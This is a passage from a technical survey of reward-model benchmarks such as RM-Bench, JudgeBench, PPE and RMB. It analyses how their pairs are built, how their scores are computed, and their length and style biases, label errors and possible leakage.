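Suppose a scorer ignores the prompt and gives answer $a$ a score of $s(a)$ and answer $b$ a score of $s(b)$. It is correct on the prompt written for $a$ if $s(a) > s(b)$, and on the prompt written for $b$ if $s(b) > s(a)$. Unless the scores tie, exactly one of these holds, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%. A tie counts as wrong on both prompts. If the scorer has to pick the best of four answers, it picks the same one for all four prompts and is right once, or 25% of the time. The most verbose answers in RMGAP average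 about 1,100 tokens and the tersest about 530, but scoring longer answers higher would not raise the scorer's accuracy above these levels.

Such a preference can still cause errors. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point when an answer fits the prompt and 3 points when it is the longer one. It will rate the longer answer higher under both prompts and score 50%, even though it correctly detects which answer fits. A low score on RMGAP can therefore mean that a reward model doesn't detect what the user wants, or that it does but gives more weight to something else.

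Zhou and Li tested 24 models and scoring methods. The table gives averages over the four domains, in percent. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt produce the same ranking of the four answers.

| Model | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.2 |
| Scorer that ignores the prompt, without ties | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
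| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four (judge) | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four (judge) | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer (judge) | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The best pairwise accuracy is 70%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads on Focus with 98%, picks the intended answer on RMGAP only 47% of the time. Guessing would score 25% on both. Part of the drop may come from the surface features that RMGAP cancels out. But matching a style to a situation is also subtler than spotting an answer to the wrong question, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributes.

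RM-Mistral-7B scores 97% on RewardBench's Chat section but 50.01% and 25.15% on RMGAP. Its rankings must change with the wording of the prompt, though not in a way that follows what the prompt asks for. If it ignored the prompt, its consistency would be 100%, and no model in the study exceeded 61%.

Some judge models score below 50%, mostly because Zhou and Li count ties as failures, as RewardMATH does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 30% when it rates each answer from 1 to 10 and 50% when it ranks the four answers.

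Balancing the answers doesn't rule out every shortcut. The model that wrote each prompt had already read the answer, so the two may share words or details, and a scorer that only counted shared words might beat 50%. The highest achievable score is also unclear. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, but they don't report how often people pick the intended answer. If two careful readers often disagreed about which definition of armed robbery suited the teenagers, 70% could be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

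## RM-Bench: one model writes both answers, with style varied on purpose

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a right answer with a wrong one in each item, and a reward model should prefer the right one regardless of length or formatting. In RMGAP, by contrast, the better answer is the one whose style suits the user. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most RM-Bench items, so a reward model can't pass by favouring the stronger model's answers.

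One prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The right answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model, scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third answer, with the same error plus a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. The extra phrase raised the score by 0.19, while the error lowered it by only 0.01.

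### The four domains

The Chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests for chatbots. Liu and colleagues removed 286 that don't depend on factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?", which left 519. The chosen response is GPT-4o's answer, and the rejected response is a version of that answer with factual errors inserted. People checked that the chosen response was correct and that the rejected one contained an error, and prompts that failed either check were dropped. The paper gives the number of remaining prompts as 183 in its text but 129 in its table of statistics.

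The wrong answers in Code and Maths are GPT-4o's own mistakes. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and Liu and colleagues took one right answer and one wrong one, using unit tests to check code and the answer key to check maths. This removes the contrast between human and model writing that undermined RewardBench's maths items. They dropped any problem for which GPT-4o's answers were all right or all wrong, which left 228 of 984 programming prompts. The remaining problems are near the limit of what GPT-4o could do in 2024, so the wrong programs are probably plausible. For maths, Liu and colleagues report starting with 447 prompts and ending with 529 items, so either some prompts supplied more than one item or one of the figures is wrong.

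The safety category has 441 items of two kinds. In 157 of them, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game. GPT-4o wrote both the chosen answer, which helps, and the rejected one, which refuses. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful. The chosen answer is a refusal written by GPT-4o, but the rejected answer is a harmful one from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama without the usual safeguards. These 284 items, about a fifth of the benchmark, are exceptions to the rule that one model writes both answers.

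A reward model could therefore pass them by marking down the smaller model's writing, but it is easier to always prefer the refusal. Every Safety item pairs a refusal with an answer that complies, so a scorer that does this gets 284 of 441 right (64%) without using the prompt. To do better, it has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with headings, lists and bold text in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. RM-Bench uses these originals as the first style. GPT-4o then removes the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarises that to make a concise one. In Chat, the right answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 when concise. In Code, the averages only fall from 664 to 503, presumably because a working program can't be shortened much.

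Three versions of each answer make nine comparisons per prompt. Write $A_{ij}$ for the accuracy when the chosen answer has style $i$ and the rejected one has style $j$, where 1 is concise, 2 is detailed and 3 is detailed with Markdown. The three scores are

$$\text{Easy}=\frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3},\quad \text{Normal}=\frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3},\quad \text{Hard}=\frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

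The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in Hard ones. Liu and colleagues calculate each score separately for the four domains and average the results with equal weight.

Suppose a scorer always prefers the more elaborate style and guesses when the styles match. Its accuracy in percent would be:

| Chosen answer | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
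|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100 | 100 | 50 |

That is 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, for an average of 50%. Guessing in all nine cells gives the same average. A scorer that uses only the content and always detects the error would score 100% in every cell. If it detected the error in 60% of items and guessed on the rest, it would score 80% in every cell.

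Real reward models judge by both content and style. Suppose one spots the error in 60% of items and chooses by style in the rest, guessing if the styles match. It would score 100% on Easy, 80% on Normal and 60% on Hard. A second model spots errors just as often but chooses by style first, and considers content only when the styles match. It would score 100%, 80% and 0%. Normal and Hard measure how well a model finds errors, first when the styles match and then when style favors the wrong answer.

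A high Hard score means little without the other two scores, because a scorer that always preferred the plainer answer would get 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy. The matrix also varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without any surrounding explanation, a bias that none of the three scores measures.

### The first results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The table shows five of them, in percent.

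| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu-2.5-DPO-13B, HH-RLHF data | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 |
| Tulu-2.5-13B reward model, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The model with the best average, 70.1%, did worse than guessing on Hard. The last model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and its scores are close to the pure style scorer's. SOLAR and the Tulu DPO model had the two highest Hard scores, but both did worse on Easy than on Hard, so a mild preference for plain answers probably explains part of their lead.

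Skywork-Reward's average Hard score of 46.6% overstates how well it detects subtle errors. It scored 34% in Chat, 28% in Maths and 31% in Code, the three domains where the errors are subtle, for an average of 31%. For the average over all four domains to be 46.6%, it must have scored about 93% in Safety, where the two answers look nothing alike.

Style is only part of the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, so in principle its correctness score could ignore length. Liu and colleagues found that this score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in Safety. In Maths and Code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so the model was missing many errors.

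Reward models may learn their preference for longer answers from their training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite figures showing that the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, then trained it again, giving some pairs more weight and others less. Its Hard score on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points, its Easy score fell by 14.0, and its average fell by 0.4. They had chosen the pair weights to raise the Hard score and lower the Easy score, so RM-Bench wasn't an independent test of the method.

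The lower Easy score may just reflect less reliance on style. A scorer that ignores style should get about the same score on all three levels, and this model's scores moved closer together, from 88% on Easy, 71% on Normal and 42% on Hard to 74%, 69% and 57%. Its Normal score didn't rise, though, so it got no better at finding errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods also raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones. A paper that reports only the gain on Hard omits the loss on Easy.

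### Planted errors

A reward model that is good at finding planted errors may be worse at finding the mistakes that models make on their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained language models to notice and correct planted errors in tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. In all but one combination of model and task, they noticed and corrected far fewer of the errors that models make on their own. The evidence on reward models is indirect, because these were toy tasks and the models corrected solutions rather than scoring them.

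The objection applies mainly to Chat, since the Code and Maths errors are natural. On Normal, Skywork-Reward scored 80% in Chat and 66% in Maths, and Nemotron scored 75% and 60%. Chat's planted errors may be easier to find than the natural ones in Maths, but the difference in subject between facts and algebra could explain the whole gap. JudgeBench and PPE, covered in the next section, use only errors from models' ordinary output.

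The right and wrong Chat answers also differ in more than the error. In the Markdown versions of the cat item, the right answer mentions the Geiger counter and the hammer, and the wrong one leaves them out. A reward model could therefore score the right answer higher for being more complete. The wrong detailed answers in Chat average 406 tokens in plain text, 16% more than the right ones, so a bias toward longer answers can lower even the Normal score. In Maths and Code, the average lengths of right and wrong answers are within about 3% of each other in every style.

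Some of the labels are doubtful too. Land and Bikel show a Chat item whose chosen answer is plainly wrong, despite the human checks. The cat item is debatable. "Superposition" is the better word for a cat that is both alive and dead, but "entanglement" isn't simply false, because the cat's survival depends on a radioactive atom and physicists describe the two as entangled.

### What rewriting changes

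RM-Bench depends on GPT-4o changing only an answer's style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that such rewrites have side effects. When they used GPT-4o to change an attribute such as sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos as well. In one test, they reversed the sentiment of a set of answers and then reversed it back, and ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original values.

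Reber and colleagues therefore compare a rewritten answer with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both have similar side effects. RM-Bench has no such correction. Its Markdown answers are originals, the plain ones are rewrites, and the concise ones are rewrites of rewrites. In every Hard comparison, the right answer has been rewritten more times than the wrong one. If rewriting makes answers worse, Hard scores will fall even for a reward model with no style bias. Reber and colleagues' method would only partly solve this, because expanding a summary can't recover the details it lost.

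In one Code item, the content changes along with the style. The program must round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in `round` function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The detailed version of that answer adds the false claim that `round` handles halves as the task requires. The concise version has the same faulty program without the claim, so it has one fewer error.

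Summarizing a wrong answer could also remove its only error, since the concise wrong answers in Chat are about a tenth as long as the detailed ones. Both concise answers would then be correct, and the label would be meaningless. Liu and colleagues describe no separate check of the rewritten answers, so it is hard to know how often this happens. It can't affect Hard, which never uses a concise wrong answer. It can affect one of the three Normal cells and two of the three Easy ones, though a reward model that prefers elaborate answers would pass those Easy cells anyway.

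### When readers want the longer answer

A Hard comparison in Chat can pair a correct answer of 40 tokens with one of nearly 500 that contains a factual error. Some readers would reasonably choose the longer answer. Land and Bikel count these pairs as a frequent source of doubtful labels, because the short answer's lack of detail can matter more than the error planted in the long one. RM-Bench always ranks correctness first. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to train a judge model, treating length and formatting as irrelevant unless the prompt asks for them. That seems right for most factual questions, but the benchmark's builders chose this rule, and users may not share it.

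Land and Bikel's evidence is also weaker here than for other benchmarks, because it relies on strong models disagreeing with the label. On a Hard comparison, these models might disagree because the extra detail misled them, which is the failure the comparison is meant to detect.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested reward models on real pairs that nobody had rewritten. It used 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the user preferred the shorter one. Five reward models agreed with the users 33% of the time on average, and the lowest agreed 20% of the time. The low Hard scores on RM-Bench therefore aren't just a product of rewriting. However, the way the pairs were selected also lowers these figures. If users generally favour longer answers, a reward model could match their usual preferences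 well and still do badly on pairs chosen because users preferred the shorter answer.

### Scores since 2024

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published scores. Its best model, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, scored 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard, for an average of 96.0%. Chen and colleagues describe their 76.1% as part of a state-of-the-art result, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2.

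Comparing these figures with each other, or with those from 2024, takes some care. The Chat scores in the first results are consistent with a set of 183 items, while Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, count only 129 unique cases in that domain. With 129 prompts, a score of 34% has a standard error between 2.4 and 4.2 points, depending on how strongly the results of the three comparisons from each prompt are correlated.

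Papers also average the domains differently. In the *BiasReducer* tests, InternLM2-7B-Reward's Hard accuracy was 19% in Chat, 25% in Code, 67% in Maths and 77% in Safety. Averaging the four domains equally gives 47%, which looks worse than guessing. *BiasReducer* counts every item equally and reports 58%, which is higher because Maths and Safety supply most of the items.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 figures also appear to weight items equally. The series' 1.7-billion-parameter model has a published Hard score of 59.7%, close to the 60.0% in *BiasReducer*, whereas an equal average of its four domains would be 54.9%. Only a tenth of the items are in Chat, so a model could in principle average 96.0% across all items with a Chat score as low as 59%. Even then, its average over the four domains would be about 90%, well above Chen and colleagues' 76.1%, which weights the domains equally.

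There is another reason to doubt how Skywork-Reward-V2 reached these scores. Land and Bikel tested another 8-billion-parameter model from the series, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench. On items from RM-Bench and other preference benchmarks that they had flagged as mislabelled, it agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that judged only quality should mostly disagree with wrong labels. They suggest that benchmark data may have leaked into the 40 million public preference pairs behind its training set, or that the model was overfitted to the benchmarks.

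In RM-Bench, the extra detail may have misled the other models on some flagged items. If so, those labels are right, and agreeing with them counts in a model's favour. But this can't explain agreement with wrong labels in benchmarks that don't vary style on purpose. Leaked items don't fully explain the scores either. The Llama model that Land and Bikel tested scored 86.5% on Hard, but a Qwen3 model of the same size, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 70.1%. Leaked items should have helped both, although one may have memorised more than the other. Fresh items would be a better test, and Liu, Yao and colleagues designed their procedure so that others can repeat it with new models and prompts.

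## JudgeBench and PPE: right and wrong answers sampled from the same model

JudgeBench and the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) build all their pairs the way RM-Bench builds its Code and Maths items. One language model answers the same checkable question several times, and the builders pair a right answer with a wrong one. All the mistakes are therefore accidental, and the two answers usually have a similar style without any rewriting.

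### How JudgeBench is built

In *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues take both answers in a pair from the same model because answers from different models differ in strength and style, and because judge models tend to favour their own writing. They also expected same-model pairs to be hard to judge, reasoning that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

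The main set has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o. Of these, 154 test knowledge with college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options each. Another 98 use reasoning puzzles and 56 use maths problems, both from LiveBench, and 42 use programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A second set has 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A program checks each answer, but it can be too strict. One question was which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right, and the model had to write the letter of its choice five times. The model correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", so the program marked it wrong. If that answer had been used as the rejected one in a pair, both answers would have chosen the correct option, and the rejected one would have been wrong only in its last letter. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the multiple-choice and LiveBench answers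 too, and dropped any answer on which it disagreed with the program. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro answers.

Across the 350 pairs, right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561, so a general preference for long answers should help very little.

### Two orders and one verdict

The order of the answers can sway a judge model, so Tan and colleagues show each judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. They count the judge as correct on a pair if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time, and as wrong if it changes its pick.

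This rule makes judge models hard to compare with scalar reward models. A judge that guesses at random each time would pass 25% of the pairs, while a scalar reward model that guesses would pass 50%, because order doesn't affect its scores. The table shows some of the first results, in percent.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
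| Skywork-Critic-8B (judge) | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort (judge) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 56.5 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

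Skywork trained its two 8-billion-parameter models, a scalar reward model and a judge, from the same Llama model. The scalar model leads by 9 points, but the judge changed its pick on 18.9% of the pairs. If each of those pairs counted as half correct, the judge would score 62.9% and the gap would disappear.

With 350 pairs, an accuracy score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The five scalar reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, so their order could easily be due to chance. The coding scores are based on only 42 pairs, so their standard error is nearly 8 points.

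In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025), Wang and colleagues still cited 64.3% as the best result for a reward model, although their table lists an earlier model at 66.9%. Their best scalar model reached 73.7%. A model that writes a critique before scoring reached 75.1%, or 78.6% when they averaged 32 of its scores.

Some scores reported in 2026 are no higher than earlier ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 73.4% and its own two models at 57.1% and 58.6%. The general judge models it compares, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a smaller subset of JudgeBench and limits how much the judge can write, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

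### PPE's 32 answers to each prompt

PPE also includes human votes, but its correctness part works like JudgeBench on a larger scale. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took prompts from five tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions with rules that a program can check). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt.

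Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, with exceptions for tests that had few usable prompts. That normally leaves prompts with 4 to 28 right answers out of 32. They then sampled up to 128 prompts for each combination of model and test, for a total of 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

To measure pairwise accuracy, PPE draws five pairs from each prompt's 32 answers, each with one right and one wrong answer. The table shows the results for a few models, in percent.

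| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 70 | 57 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

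Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored highest of the five scalar models on JudgeBench, but it does worse than every other trained reward model in Frick and colleagues' pairwise results on PPE. Two benchmarks built in nearly the same way can therefore rank the same model differently. Their questions and generators differ, and JudgeBench's small size may also contribute.

The last row shows that sampling both answers from one model doesn't always remove artifacts. Judging by its name, NaiveVerbosityModel scores longer answers higher. It scores close to 50% on four of the tests but only 31% on MBPP-Plus, so the wrong programs there must usually be longer. A scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get about 69%, more than any model in the table except the OffsetBias one. That model's training data included many pairs meant to counter biases such as a preference for length, which may have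 helped it here without making it better at finding bugs.

### Best-of-N curves from the same pool

The same 32 answers can also simulate best-of-N sampling. Frick and colleagues draw a random set $S_K$ of $K$ answers, let the reward model $R$ pick its favourite, and check whether the pick is right. Writing $g(s)=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average over many draws is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[g\left(\underset{s\in S_K}{\arg\max}\ R(s)\right)\right]$$

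PPE plots how often a reward model's top-scored answer is right when it chooses among $K$ sampled answers, for every $K$ from 1 to 32. This curve can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in pairwise accuracy. Suppose 16 of the 32 answers are right, and a reward model ranks them all above 15 of the wrong ones but puts the last wrong answer at the very top. It ranks the right answer higher in 94% of the pairs that match a right answer with a wrong one. Its curve starts at 50% with one answer, reaches 84% with four, and falls to 0% with 32, because the sample then always includes the top-ranked wrong answer.

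Some real curves also fall, but less steeply. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at 56.5% and ended at 46.2%, while Athene-RM-70B only fell from 63.3% to 60.5%, averaged over the five tests.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's PPE scores predict how users rate chatbots trained with it. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models, and had Chatbot Arena users compare the resulting chatbots. The correlation between mean pairwise accuracy and the users' ratings, calculated from their rounded figures, is about 0.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

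### Which questions survive

Both benchmarks need questions that the generator sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If it is right with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance that $k$ answers include both kinds is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

JudgeBench used five answers per MMLU-Pro question. The table compares this with 32 answers, with and without PPE's usual 10–90% filter.

| Generator is right | Both kinds among 5 | Both kinds among 32 | 4 to 28 right among 32 |
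|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 23% | 81% | 7% |
| 50% of the time | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% of the time | 23% | 81% | 7% |

Questions that the model answers correctly about 50% of the time are therefore the most likely to be kept. Questions it gets right 5% or 95% of the time are kept equally often, but the rejected answer is a rare mistake at 95%, while the chosen answer is rare at 5%. A reward model that favours the answers language models usually give would tend to fail on the 5% questions.

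Most questions drop out. Of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions that Tan and colleagues tried, only 347 had both right and wrong answers from GPT-4o, and 233 had both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This selection makes sense for a reward model that will choose among the same generator's answers, since its choice matters only when some are right and some are wrong. A different generator would give mixed answers to a different set of questions.

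This selection also lowers the generator's own score as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. Claude's pairs seem harder in general, but GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's, so most of Claude's 20-point drop probably comes from judging its own uncertain answers. JudgeBench puts only the generator at a special disadvantage, unlike benchmarks that keep items because the models under test fail on them.

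In PPE, difficulty depends on which model generated the answers, even when the filter is the same. Frick and colleagues measure AUC, roughly the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. All 13 trained reward models had a lower AUC on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Llama-3-8B's or Gemma-2-9b's. GPT-4o-mini may make subtler mistakes, or the questions it is unsure about may be harder.

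Pairs built this way also become less useful as models improve. A newer model may correctly answer every question that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so a reward model used to train it would never have to compare right and wrong answers to those questions. Builders can repeat the procedure with a newer generator, but the public copy of JudgeBench on ScalerLab's Hugging Face page still has 620 pairs and was last updated in October 2024.

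### Answers that are right by luck

Frick and colleagues introduced their 10% cut-off partly to remove answers that reach the right option through nonsensical reasoning, but it can't remove many of them. A generator that guesses blindly among ten options would get at least 4 of 32 answers right, and so pass the cut-off, on 40% of questions. With four options, as in GPQA, it would pass on 97%.

Real generators seldom guess blindly, so these figures are rough upper limits. Still, lucky guesses may help explain why even the best model in the PPE table gets only 63% on GPQA. If both answers contain bad reasoning and one happens to end on the right letter, the reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them, and only a reward model that has already learned the answer would reliably pick the correct one.

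### Solving the problem instead of judging the answers

A judge that can solve the problem can choose the answer whose final result matches its own, without evaluating the reasoning in either answer. Most of the judge results on JudgeBench come from a prompt that tells the judge to write its own answer first. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with that prompt, compared with 50.9% when it had to choose without any explanation.

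Tan and colleagues compared how well four models solved the JudgeBench questions directly with how well they judged the pairs. The table shows the scores of three of these models, in percent.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
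| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The overall figures for judging and solving are close, as would be expected if judges mostly solved the problem themselves and chose the wrong answer when they made the same mistake as its author. In coding, however, all three models were much worse at judging programs than at writing them. Two working programs can look very different, so a judge can't just compare its own program with the two it is given and has to find the bug. The rule about answer order also lowers the judging figures.

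A high score on the knowledge or maths items may show that a judge knows the subject, not that it can follow someone else's argument. Subject knowledge may be enough for choosing among answers to exam questions. It is less useful when the judge can't solve the problem, which is when being able to check other people's reasoning would matter most. *S2J* (2025) treats solving and judging as separate abilities, and aims to close the gap between how well judge models do each.

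Scalar reward models score an answer without first writing out a solution, which may be one reason four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested got exactly 50% on coding. They can still have learned facts that let them recognise a right answer, so their scores on the knowledge items are ambiguous in the same way.

### Work without an answer key

This method needs questions with checkable answers, so it leaves out most of what people ask chatbots to write, such as stories, advice and emails. Even for checkable questions, correctness is only part of what makes an answer good. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but an answer key can't be used to rank two correct answers or to give credit for a clear explanation that goes wrong in the last line.

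In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on the preferences of programmers, whom they had asked to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. It scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, while a model also trained on general and science preferences scored 66.7%. The difference is only five of the 42 pairs, but a reward model that had learned to value readable code could lose points here whenever the buggy program had better comments.

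## RMB and RewardBench 2: one good answer among several rejected ones

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to score answers to requests that have no answer key. It groups the same scored answers into both ordinary pairs and lists, in which a reward model has to score one answer above several others. Lists are closer to best-of-N sampling, where a single overrated answer can spoil the result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, June 2025) uses lists throughout and labels the answers by a different method in each of its six domains.

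### How RMB orders its answers

Most RMB prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper reports 3,197 prompts in total, but its tables add up to 3,155, made up of 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 prompts that invite harm. Fourteen language models wrote the answers, from the small Vicuna-7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4 first lists up to five features that a good answer to the prompt would have. It then rates each answer separately from 1 to 5, in half points, according to how many of the features the answer has. For the harmful prompts, the features concern harmlessness, but a bare refusal doesn't automatically get full marks. If two answers are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance scores higher.

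A pair is two answers to the same prompt whose scores differ by less than 2.5 points. A list has a winner and at least two answers that scored lower. Suppose five answers score 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1.5. The answers that scored 5 and 3 can form a pair, but those that scored 5 and 1.5 are too far apart. The top answer can be the winner in a list with the other four, and one of the answers that scored 4 can be the winner in another list with the two lowest. According to its tables, RMB has 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists.

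On a random sample of pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's order 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. The table shows some models' scores in percent.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B (scalar) | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
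| GPT-4o (judge) | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 78.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B (scalar) | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (judge) | 75.3 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (judge) | 67.5 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Across all 19 models, scores are about 18 points lower on lists than on pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that lists are harder and separate the models better. Because a list contains more comparisons than a pair, both effects would appear to some extent with any reward model and any answers.

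### What extra rejected answers do to a score

For a given prompt, let $F$ be the chance that the chosen answer outscores one rejected answer picked at random from those available. $F$ varies from prompt to prompt, and its average is the pairwise accuracy $p$. If the builder draws $m$ rejected answers independently, the chosen answer beats all of them with probability $F^m$. The accuracy on the whole benchmark is then the average of $F^m$, and it has limits on both sides:

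$$p^m \le \mathbb{E}[F^m] \le p$$

The upper limit holds because the chosen answer can't outscore all the rejected answers more often than it outscores any one of them. The lower limit holds because the average of a power is never less than the power of the average. Accuracy is at the lower limit, $p^m$, when $F$ is the same for every prompt, and at the upper limit, $p$, when the chosen answer outscores all the rejected answers on some prompts and none on the others. With three rejected answers, a reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 90% will therefore score between 72.9% and 90%.

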